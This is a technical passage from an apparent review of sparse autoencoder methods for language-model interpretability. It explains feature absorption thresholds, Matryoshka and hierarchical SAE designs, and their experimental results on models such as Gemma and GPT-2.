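λ + α²k ≤ λk, which means λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For example, let α be 0.5 and let apple and pear both be active, so k is 2 and the threshold is 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.5. With λ at 0.6, the loss is 1.2 using the two child features and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 using the parent, so the distinction between apple and pear disappears. With λ at 0.4, the loss is 0.8 using the children and 0.9 using the parent, so the distinction remains. With four active children, the threshold falls to 0.33. With one, replacing the child with the parent never lowers the loss, because the parent uses just as many features and reconstructs less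 accurately. Distinctions are most likely to be lost between concepts that appear together and differ little.

The formula compares only two extreme dictionaries, and it assumes that two fruits make the fruit component twice as strong. On artificial data built to these assumptions, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 combinations of family size and α. This is limited support for the formula, because the check compared the same two quantities that the formula is derived from. In actual SAEs trained on such data, the change occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 combinations. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's differences.

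For a real model, *HiPACE* used WordNet families and public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers measured how much better the SAEs' decoder directions matched a family's parent direction than its children's directions. A family with a higher threshold should be less likely to collapse, so this gap should be smaller. They chose the exact measure using 50 families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. With family size held constant, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of children gave an equally strong result.

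The correlations show that the dictionary's structure follows real word families, but they do not confirm the threshold. The estimate for real families uses the number of children in the family, not the number active at once. When family size is held constant, mainly α varies. A negative correlation then means that families whose children are more distinct have less parent-like structure in the dictionary, which other explanations would also predict. The researchers had preregistered a different measure, based on which feature fires most strongly. To count as a success, it needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They developed the successful measure afterwards, with a different version for each layer.

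### What a larger dictionary adds

Larger dictionaries do find concepts that smaller ones lack. To distinguish these from finer versions of concepts the smaller ones already have, Leask and colleagues moved features between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and should replace its counterparts there.

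Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In their SAEs for GPT-2, features usually improved the reconstruction if their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7, so the team counted these features as new. The best threshold for Gemma was 0.4, which suggests that the boundary between "new" and "finer" features is partly a matter of convention.

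One of the new features in the dictionary of 1,536 features responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match among the smaller dictionary's 768 features has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all such new features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Replacing old features with their finer counterparts mostly made the description sparser.

Bussmann and colleagues summarise the result by saying that one feature in three is new when a dictionary doubles in size. For the step from 768 to 1,536 features, Leask and colleagues count 657 features (43%) in the larger dictionary without a close match in the smaller one. Some of these may not be due to the larger size, since about 6% of features had no close match even between two SAEs of equal size.

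Some of the finer features resembled several old ones at once, as expected from composition. To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 features. This meta-SAE has 2,304 features and describes each direction with about four of them. It breaks an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that include science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The last part fits the first-letter experiments, since a feature for a name can absorb the feature for its first letter. Many of the parts also resemble features in an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a large dictionary's features are partly combinations of a smaller one's.

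The meta-SAE's decomposition is incomplete and accounts for about 55% of the variation among the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong answers were random features, so the test shows that the parts are related to the original feature, but not that they capture everything in it.

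These results count against the hope that a large enough SAE would find the model's basic concepts, which would require a complete list of indivisible features. The small dictionaries were incomplete, and many features in the large one could be divided further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives such a list, though they tested only two models and no very large SAEs.

Two dictionaries with the same number of features can describe a model at different levels of detail. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ConSDL, a method that uses sparse coding to find features that recur across training runs. In Pythia-160M, one "baseball" feature from an ordinary SAE matched several ConSDL features, for team names, pitching and field positions. In an image model, a larger ConSDL dictionary divided "Golden Retriever" into several visual attributes, while ordinary SAEs of the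 same size largely kept the broad concept.

Leask and colleagues advise training SAEs of several sizes and using whichever works best for the task. Their tests support this, because the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets when they used a single feature to classify texts, for instance by sentiment or language. But training and testing several SAEs takes a lot of compute, and it produces separate lists of features, with nothing to link "fruit" in one dictionary to "apple" in another.

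## Training one dictionary at several sizes

A Matryoshka SAE places a small dictionary inside a large one. Its features form a single ordered list, and its training loss requires the first part of the list to reconstruct activations without the rest. The fruit feature in the small dictionary is therefore the same feature as in the large one, whereas SAEs trained separately at each size have unrelated lists. Nesting the dictionaries greatly reduces absorption for a small loss of accuracy, but the order of the list does not link "apple" to "fruit".

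### One loss for each prefix

A prefix is the first m features of the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues choose several prefix sizes, the last of which is the whole dictionary, and compute a reconstruction from each:

x̂ₘ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = (sum over the chosen m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²) + αA

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and b is a learned offset. The auxiliary term A retrains features that have stopped firing, and α is its weight.

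The encoder runs only once per input. In the main experiments, a rule called BatchTopK then keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so that each input has k active features on average. Training adds up the contributions of the first group of features and records the error, then adds each remaining group in turn and records the error again. These errors are summed, and each feature affects the error recorded when its group is added and every error after that, so a feature in the first group affects all of them.

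The auxiliary term usually trains inactive features on the error that the full dictionary leaves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, points out that this error is much smaller than the error an early feature has to help reduce. Giving each prefix its own auxiliary term worked better, especially at a low L0.

The fruit example from the discussion of absorption shows why general features tend to come first. Apple (2% of inputs) has activation f + a and other fruit (8%) has activation f, where f and a are orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose the smallest prefix has room for one feature. If that feature has direction f and fires on all fruit, the average error is 0.02, all of it on apple. If it has direction f + a and fires only on apple, it reconstructs apple exactly but leaves an error of 1 on all other fruit, for an average of 0.08. The general feature gives the lower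 loss because it helps on more inputs, and a later group can add the direction a for apple.

The order of the features depends on how much error each one removes across all the data, which is not quite the same as how general it is. A feature for a very common phrase can remove more error than one for a rare general concept, and so take its place in a small prefix.

### What it costs to silence the parent

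In an ordinary SAE, any cost per active feature makes absorption worthwhile, because the reconstruction stays exact and uses one feature fewer. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the apple from the small prefix. Suppose this prefix contains only the fruit feature, and the full dictionary adds the apple feature:

| On an apple | Apple feature's direction | Error of small prefix | Error of full dictionary | Active features |
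|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit feature fires | a | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fruit feature is silent | f + a | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When the fruit feature fires, the small prefix misses only a, whose squared length is 1. When it does not fire, the small prefix misses f + a, whose squared length is 2. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, the total is 1 + 2λ in the first case and 2 + λ in the second, so absorption lowers the loss only if λ is greater than 1. That penalty is so high that an ordinary SAE with the same λ would not use the fruit feature on any fruit, since leaving it out adds an error of only 1.

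BatchTopK has no such penalty, but silencing the fruit feature lets another feature activate instead. Absorption then reduces the total loss only if that other feature lowers the summed errors by more than 1.

The extra loss does not prevent every form of absorption. If the penalty depends on how strongly features fire, the fruit feature can fire slightly more weakly on apples instead of not firing at all, which is known as soft absorption. Suppose it fires at 1 − δ instead of 1, and the apple feature makes up the difference in the full reconstruction. The small prefix's error is then 1 + δ², while the penalty falls by λδ, which is more than the added error when δ is small. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when δ is 0.05, so the fruit feature would fire 5% more weakly on apples than on other fruit.

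The protection against absorption also requires a prefix that includes the parent but not the child. If "fruit" and "apple" are in the same group, every prefix includes both or neither, so absorption lowers the training loss as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. More prefixes should therefore reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten prefixes, and found that absorption was worst with three and slightly lower with ten than with five. But with ten, the language model performed much worse when using the reconstructions, and the features scored worse on automatic interpretability tests.

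Preserving a parent feature can make its child features easier to lose. *HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, calculates when children collapse into their parent, and includes the case of a Matryoshka SAE whose smallest prefix always represents the parent. Each later feature then adds only what distinguishes one child, which reduces the error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so the distinction is lost once λ exceeds α². In the earlier example, with apple and pear both active and α at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Tests on artificial data showed the predicted fall, but the result holds only if the smallest prefix learns the parent's direction.

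### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues first trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features. In the standard SAE, parent features stopped firing when their child features fired, while in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active. On the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a separate feature for "Lily", but its general feature for female words still fired on that name.

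The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens of text. The dictionary had 65,536 features, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The comparison below is with a standard BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

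Training took about 50% longer with the five prefixes. The lower accuracy is expected, because the loss rules out some of the sparsest solutions. The lower accuracy also had little effect at higher L0 values, where replacing the language model's activations with either SAE's reconstructions harmed its predictions about equally.

The first-letter test covers only one kind of hierarchy, but the Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than six other designs on two other benchmarks. In one, the researchers switched off the features for one class of text and checked whether a classifier lost accuracy on that class but not on others. In the second, they removed an unwanted association, such as the one between "nurse" and "female", by switching off the features that carried it. On both benchmarks, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000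 to 65,000 features, while those of other designs often fell.

The advantage did not appear in a small model trained only on chess, where the true concepts are known from the board. Matryoshka SAEs matched other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the high L0 values are unusually large for this model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. That could explain the slightly worse results at high L0, but it doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at low L0.

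Developers have nevertheless adopted the method beyond experiments. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used Matryoshka training for a public collection of SAEs covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Using a prefix as a dictionary

The benchmarks above use all of a Matryoshka SAE's features. To test whether the smaller prefixes work as dictionaries on their own, Bussmann and colleagues trained another Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 features and compared each prefix with a standard SAE of the same size and L0.

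The smallest prefix contained 2,304 features, a sixteenth of the full dictionary. On an average token, 22 features were active in this prefix and 32 in the full dictionary, so the other 34,560 features added only about ten to a typical token's explanation.

At every size, the standard SAE explained more of the variance than the matching prefix. As the prefixes got larger, the language model's performance differed less between the two sets of reconstructions. Someone who needs only one small dictionary and cares mainly about accuracy would do better to train it separately.

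But the Matryoshka features overlapped less. Bussmann and colleagues tested this with meta-SAEs, the second-stage SAEs that Leask and colleagues used to break decoder directions into shared parts. At the largest dictionary size, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance among the standard SAE's directions and 42% among the Matryoshka SAE's. The gap widened with dictionary size, as one would expect if larger standard SAEs stored more copies of general concepts inside specific features.

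### How much each prefix should count

A small prefix is in effect a small SAE, so it is prone to hedging, in which a general feature mixes in part of its special cases. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

The two faults shift a general feature's encoder direction in opposite ways, so Chanin and colleagues try to make them cancel by multiplying each prefix's part of the loss by a weight β. The method reduces to a standard SAE when β is 0 for every prefix except the full dictionary, and to a standard Matryoshka SAE when every β is 1. On artificial data with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 on the small prefix produced nearly perfect features.

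Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 features, and made each prefix's weight a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. A fraction of about 0.75 worked best on several benchmarks, including feature splitting and classification with a few features, and absorption remained low. This fraction gives weights of 1 for the full dictionary and 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 for the smaller prefixes. Results on the test that removes unwanted associations were better with a higher fraction, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They also show that one weight per prefix cannot always balance every parent against its children, since a common child affects its parent more than a rare one does.

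Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, but preferred equal ones. Weighting each prefix by the number of features it added brought the language model's performance level with that of a standard SAE but increased absorption. With the five prefixes of the main experiment, this rule gives the smallest prefix about 6% of the largest prefix's weight, compared with 32% in Chanin and colleagues' preferred setting. This difference helps reconcile the two findings, since reducing the smaller prefixes' weights moderately seems to help with hedging, while reducing them drastically brings back much of the absorption.

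Bussmann and colleagues also tried training each group while preventing the errors of larger prefixes from changing the features of smaller ones. At a low L0, this reduced absorption further, but it made the features worse for classification and for removing unwanted associations. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the same change produced the strongest hedging. General features apparently benefit from some adjustment to the specific features that follow them.

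### Nesting by the number of active features

Researchers also use the name "Matryoshka" for a different design, in which the dictionary stays the same size and the number of active features changes. The first reconstruction uses the few features that are strongest on the input, and later ones use more. Each reconstruction can draw on the whole dictionary rather than a prefix of it, so this design limits how many concepts an explanation contains but not which ones are available.

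Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. Their loss is

loss = α₁‖x − x̂₍ₖ₁₎‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₍ₖ₂₎‖² + … + αₕ‖x − x̂₍ₖₕ₎‖²

where each reconstruction uses the k strongest features and the values of k are powers of two. The weights α are either all equal or largest for the smallest k. After training, a person can choose any k, or keep every feature with a positive score.

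When every positive score was kept, the version with larger weights for small k left 0.7% of the variance unexplained on a large image collection, and 83% of its features were zero on an average image. The version with equal weights left 0.2% unexplained, with 75% of its features at zero. A standard SAE with a penalty left 0.4% unexplained, with 65% at zero. SAEs trained for a single k were sparser but less accurate, leaving 17% unexplained for a k of 64 and 1.1% for a k of 256.

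These are good scores for compression, but 83% zeros in a dictionary of 6,144 features leaves more than 1,000 active on each image, while the CLIP activation has only 768 numbers. A readable explanation would have to keep only the strongest features. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by rebuilding each activation from its strongest features, adding more each time. With very few features, their SAE was slightly less accurate than one trained with a k of 32, but it overtook that SAE as features were added and kept improving.

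HierarchicalTopK, by Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, averages the error over every number of active features up to a maximum K:

loss = (1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

They trained one such SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and K = 128, and compared it with standard SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE matched or beat each standard SAE at the k that the standard one was trained for. Its features were almost as easy to interpret automatically with 128 active as with 32, while the standard SAEs became harder to interpret as k rose. When the researchers reduced k after training, far fewer features almost stopped firing in the single SAE than in the standard ones.

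A training step took about 1% longer than for a standard SAE with equally optimised code, because one pass can add the features in order and record all the errors. Computing the error at only every eighth value of k gave equally good results. Balagansky and colleagues tested only this model and relied on automatic measures of interpretability.

A person who wants explanations of adjustable length therefore gets them with little extra work, but the short explanations may not contain the general concepts. The strongest feature on a picture of an apple may well be "apple", with "fruit" further down the list or missing. On an apple, a dictionary with the directions f and a has an error of 1 using one feature and 0 using both, for an average of 0.5. A dictionary with f and f + a represents the apple exactly with one feature, so its average error is 0. This averaged loss therefore favors absorption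 even without a sparsity penalty, whereas the loss on dictionary prefixes discourages it.

Balagansky and colleagues report that their features tended to fire less often but more strongly than standard ones, and that the loss encourages features that can reconstruct an input on their own. Both observations fit this calculation, although their experiments did not measure absorption.

### What changes between training runs

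If we use the smallest prefix as the general level of an explanation, it matters whether another training run would produce the same features. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B to look for a stable core of features.

After each run, they scored the features in the smallest reconstruction. A feature's score was its strength multiplied by the effect that a small change along its decoder direction would have on the language model's next-word prediction error. They kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the total score, copied those features' encoder directions into the next run, and held them fixed. Everything else started again from random values, including the decoder directions of the kept features.

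After seven runs, 197 features were selected in both of the last two. As a check, the researchers trained an SAE with 197 random encoder directions instead, and it almost stopped using them. The selected directions are therefore useful for more than one dictionary. But each run received the core from the previous run, so the result does not show that independent runs would find the same 197 features.

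How much of the core carried over from run to run depended heavily on sparsity. A substantial part did when an average of 160 or 320 features outside the core were active, but little did when the average was 20 to 80. The absorption rate of 0.05 comes from an SAE with an L0 of 40, so Matryoshka training gave that result in the sparsity range where the important general features seem least stable.

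SAEs trained with the final core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their features became much harder to interpret automatically at the lowest L0 values. A core feature's meaning can also change. Martin-Linares and Ling note that even with the same encoder direction, a feature can fire at a different threshold and add something different to the reconstruction.

### An order without parents

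Prefixes place each feature roughly between general and specific, but they don't give it a parent. "Apple" may come after "fruit", but it also comes after thousands of unrelated features. In the main Gemma experiment, the first group has 2,048 features and the second has 4,096, which allows about 8.4 million pairs between them. Nothing in the loss identifies which pairs are related.

A prefix also sets the level of detail for all subjects together. Moving to a larger prefix adds detail everywhere, including on subjects the person isn't asking about. The cuts through a tree described earlier can instead list apple and pear separately while keeping vegetables together.

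Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAE++* that every larger prefix reuses the same early features, so an error in a general feature can spread to all the more specific levels. They describe mathematically how this could happen, but don't claim that it always does.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether general features stay active when detail is added. It used the Matryoshka-trained SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 to compare the features active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active and those for "yellow" should become active too. SAEs that were wide enough behaved this way on artificial data, but on real sentences, some of the noun's features turned off when adjectives were added. This may be partly due to the language model, since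 its activation for a noun also depends on the surrounding words.

Turning an ordered list into a hierarchy takes a separate step to find the links between features. Bussmann and colleagues found them for their standard SAEs of different sizes by checking how closely a general feature's activation strengths matched a specific feature's on the inputs where the specific one fired. Some specific features matched several general ones, but the published diagrams show only the best match for each specific feature.

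## Training dictionaries with explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE puts "fruit" before "apple" in a list but does not record that they are related. Several newer designs include parent–child links in the dictionary and learn them together with the features, and another builds the hierarchy into the order of encoding. In some designs, a link means that "apple" adds detail to "fruit", while in others it means that "fruit" is a summary that can replace "apple" and "pear".

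### A small dictionary for each general feature

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which a specific concept's vector is the general concept's vector plus an offset. The top level of their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) is an ordinary SAE whose features act as parents. Each parent has its own small dictionary of child features.

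The top-level encoder scores every parent and keeps the 32 highest. For each of these, one matrix compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, the parent's small dictionary keeps the child that scores highest on them, and another matrix expands that child's contribution to full size. The reconstruction is

x̂ = sum over the active parents j of (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼcⱼ)

Here zⱼdⱼ is the parent's contribution, cⱼ is the child's contribution in the compressed space, and Uⱼ is the matrix that expands it.

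Each parent's small dictionary runs only when that parent is active, which saves most of the computation. For example, a dictionary for Gemma 2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers each, might have 16,384 parents with 16 children each, or about 262,000 children in all. Scoring the parents takes about 38 million multiplications, and handling the children of the 32 active parents adds about 0.6 million, less than 2%. Scoring a flat dictionary with the same total number of features would take about 640 million.

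The main part of the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂ₜₒₚ‖²

where x̂ₜₒₚ uses only the parents. The second term encourages parents to carry meaning of their own instead of only switching their children on. Two further small penalties discourage overlap between parents and weak activations, but Muchane and colleagues saw no clear effect of either on interpretability.

This structure removes one reason for absorption. In an ordinary SAE that keeps the k highest scores, silencing "fruit" on an apple frees a place for another feature. In an H-SAE, the apple child takes up none of the 32 places and is available only while "fruit" is active, so silencing "fruit" gains nothing. But another top-level feature could still learn "apple" with the fruit direction merged into it. It would also use one place and would reduce the second term of the loss, so the only pressure against it is the limited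 number of top-level features. The design guarantees that a child never fires without its own parent, but the fruit feature may still fail to fire on some apples.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs with the same number of top-level features. With 64 children per parent, an H-SAE matched a standard SAE that needed four times the computation. Some of this gain may come from using more features per activation, since the H-SAE can use up to 32 children in addition to its 32 parents, while the standard SAE is limited to 32 features.

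In the first-letter test, absorption was also lower in the H-SAEs and grew more slowly with dictionary size. In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE, so the H-SAE had somewhat fewer language-specific copies of the same concept.

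Many of the learned families make sense, but parents and children are related in different ways. A "marriage" parent has children for "engagement" and "divorce", and a "Bay Area" parent has one for "Stanford". A divorce is not a kind of marriage, so replacing "divorce" with "marriage" to get a coarser explanation could make the explanation false, as with "racket" and "tennis".

An H-SAE also has only two levels and keeps only one child per active parent. If "green" and "apple" were both children of "fruit", they could not be active together. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a variant that keeps several children for each active parent.

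### Why firing together is not enough

Before these designs, researchers usually looked for parents and children by checking which features fired together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the underlying measure activation coverage:

coverage = (inputs where parent and child both fire) / (inputs where the child fires)

A coverage of 1 means the parent is active whenever the child is. This fits the definition of a parent, but Cao and colleagues found unrelated pairs that also pass the test.

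Feature 1343, for example, responds mainly to time words such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. It has three children according to coverage. Two respond to more specific time words, but the third, feature 15275, responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fires only weakly on these political words, but coverage counts weak and strong activations equally. Very common features cause a similar problem. Feature 3098 in another SAE fires on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet it has perfect coverage of many specific features.

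Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent and child to both help build the child's concept. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and use the probe's direction t as the direction of the child's concept. With all directions scaled to length 1, the score is

score = min(t·d_child, t·d_parent)

Suppose the fruit feature's direction is (1, 0), the apple feature adds (0, 1), and the probe for apple points halfway between them. The probe's dot product with each direction is 0.71, so the score is 0.71. If the political feature points along its probe and the time feature is at a right angle to that probe, the dot products are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.

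The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself either. Feature 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as number prefixes, but its direction is closer to the probe for "Monday" than the time feature's direction is, so the score alone would make the prefix feature the better parent. Coverage is needed to check that a proposed parent is broad enough to include the child.

### Learning which parent gets which children

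An H-SAE gives every parent the same number of children. The Tree SAE instead arranges its features in tiers and lets training change the links between parents and children. Each feature has at most one parent, which must be in an earlier tier. A gating rule sets a child's strength to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so if "fruit" is inactive, "apple" and its child "green apple" must be inactive too. The rule gives every linked pair perfect coverage by construction.

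The Tree SAE encourages the reconstruction condition by adding up the errors after each tier, as the Matryoshka loss does for prefixes, except that children can contribute only when the gating rule allows it. A further term can retrain inactive features. In a simplified model with one parent, one child and one concept, Cao and colleagues show that a standard loss allows the parent to be unrelated to the child's concept, while the combined loss pushes the parent towards it. The parent may also learn the child's concept completely, leaving the child with nothing to add. Because the model has no sibling concepts, it can't be used to test whether the parent stays general.

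Because of gating, a child whose parent seldom fires gets little training. The Tree SAE therefore periodically reassigns unused children. It adds up the training loss on the inputs where each parent fires, then gives each unused child to the parent with the most loss per child, counting the one being placed. Suppose there are four children to place and the totals are 12 for fruit, 5 for vegetables and 2 for bread. Fruit gets the first two, because 12 and 12/2 are both more than 5. Vegetables get the third, because 5 is more than 12/3, and fruit gets the fourth, because 12/3 is more than 5/2 or 2.

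The procedure moves only children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. It assigns them to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly, without comparing meanings, so a moved child has to learn something that suits its new parent. Halfway through training, any children that are still inactive lose their parents and can fire freely.

Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with two and four tiers on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Each had 24,576 features, with L0 between 32 and 80. The Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better at reconstruction. They also had many more pairs that met both conditions. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they divide the parent's inputs rather than duplicate one another.

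The test for valid pairs uses the conditions that the Tree SAE was designed to meet, so it mainly shows that training achieved its aim. The researchers also tested pairs that they found afterwards from firing patterns in the same Tree SAE. The built-in links were only slightly more accurate than these pairs, so much of the Tree SAE's advantage seems to come from better features, and less from the built-in links themselves.

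The lower tiers also have few active features. At an L0 of 32, the two-tier version had about 26 active features in the first tier and 6 in the second, so most of a typical explanation has no parent–child detail.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Tree SAEs have more dead features, which never fire, than other designs, and that some links still break the reconstruction condition. In one four-tier run, moving unused children reduced the share of dead features almost to zero, while a run without this step ended with 8% dead in one tier. But both runs applied the retraining term to every tier, whereas the main experiments applied it only to the first, which improved reconstruction but left more features dead. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might solve the problem.

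### Explaining what is left over

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep a flat dictionary and put the hierarchy into the order of encoding. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses features one at a time. The remainder r starts as the whole activation. At each step, the encoder finds the feature direction d with the largest dot product with r, adds the feature to the explanation, and subtracts its contribution:

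new r = r − (d·r)d

If the activation of "apple" in "a green apple" is (2, 0.5) and the dictionary contains fruit (1, 0) and green (0, 1), the first step chooses fruit at strength 2. This leaves (0, 0.5), so the second step chooses green at strength 0.5.

After each step, the remainder is at a right angle to the feature just chosen. The theory of hierarchical geometry suggests that a child's contribution should be at a right angle to its parent in the same way. This is guaranteed only for the latest feature, but Costa and colleagues found that remainders were often nearly at right angles to all the earlier features too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also proves that the error falls with every step, so a person can lengthen an explanation without retraining the SAE or making the reconstruction worse.

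Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 20 concepts, including three parents with three children each. At low and moderate similarity between siblings, the MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity within them. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but made siblings point away from each other. On four image models, MP-SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

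The results on language models were much less encouraging. Chanin (2025) found in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* that MP-SAEs had much more absorption than ordinary SAEs. Cao and colleagues found the same on GPT-2 small, where the MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but the least interpretable features.

The fruit example shows how this can happen. Let an apple's activation be f + a, where f and a have length 1 and are at a right angle. A separate fruit feature, with direction f, has a dot product of 1 with this activation. A merged apple feature, with direction (f + a)/√2, has a dot product of √2, or about 1.41, so the encoder selects it first and leaves no remainder for the fruit feature to reconstruct. Because the loss depends only on the final remainder, using the merged feature frees a step for something else. The right-angle rule prevents the second feature from repeating the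 first, but it does not make the first feature general.

*SynthSAEBench* gives another reason to distrust the reconstruction scores. Its artificial data contains 16,384 known features, whose directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, MP-SAEs explained more variance, but their features matched the true ones less well. Every other type of SAE explained less variance. The step-by-step encoder can apparently combine overlapping directions to fit the remainder without representing the concepts in the data. Costa and colleagues' artificial test may have missed this problem because it had only 20 concepts. They present the MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical representations and do not claim it is a better SAE overall.

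### Parents that summarise their children

In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, an apple's explanation includes both "fruit" and the detail that makes it an apple. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead make the general and specific features alternatives. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and each one reconstructs the activation on its own. The links connect neighbouring sizes, and each link adds a loss that is lowest when the parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's:

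link loss = ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

During training, the method also randomly replaces parents with their children in the reconstruction at a rate of 5%. If a parent and its children are interchangeable, a person can list apple and pear separately while keeping vegetables as one entry, as a cut through a tree requires.

A parent and its child cannot be fully interchangeable, though. If the parent contributes f on an apple and the child contributes f + a, the link loss is 1, the squared length of a. The loss reaches zero only if the child drops the detail that distinguishes it from its parent. Luo and colleagues chose a weight of only 0.01 for the link loss to balance agreement between levels against reconstruction accuracy.

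Every 5,000 training steps, the method assigns each feature a parent, which is the feature in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of features with the weakest matches stay unlinked, since not every concept has a natural parent. One tree starts with a general feature for time and divides it into daily and longer periods. The daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning.

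On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, these links were more consistent than links added afterwards between four separately trained SAEs. The researchers measured how often a parent was active with no active child, or inactive with at least one active child. This mismatch was 21.3 with the full method and 29.7 without the link loss. Random replacement accounted for only 0.9 of the improvement. The largest SAE scored 0.922 on absorption, compared with 0.844 for a standard SAE (higher is better), and explained almost the same share of the variance. But a child can still fire without its parent, because nothing in the design prevents it.

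A parent can also summarise its children's directions instead of their activity. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE did this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a finished one. *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the two SAEs together, so the upper one can also change the features it groups. The lower SAE reconstructs the model's activations, while the upper SAE takes each lower feature's decoder direction as input and learns parts that these directions share.

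Zhao and colleagues reject the more obvious approach of stacking, where the upper SAE reads the lower one's list of active features. If two of 100 features are active, there are 4,950 possible pairs. An upper SAE that represents each pair by one of 20 features can vary only which feature is active and how strongly, so it must confuse many pairs. They prove a general version of this limit. The proof rules out rebuilding every combination from a sparser summary, but such a summary can still be useful to a reader.

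Like *SAE++*, they object to nesting because larger Matryoshka prefixes inherit errors from smaller ones. With five prefixes, an error in the smallest one counts five times. When they count each such error once, their theorem shows only that the new design's error is at most equal to the nested design's. The theorem also compares different kinds of mistakes: irrelevant directions in one design and wrong parents for single features in the other. It does not consider a bad upper-level feature, which could misgroup all its children.

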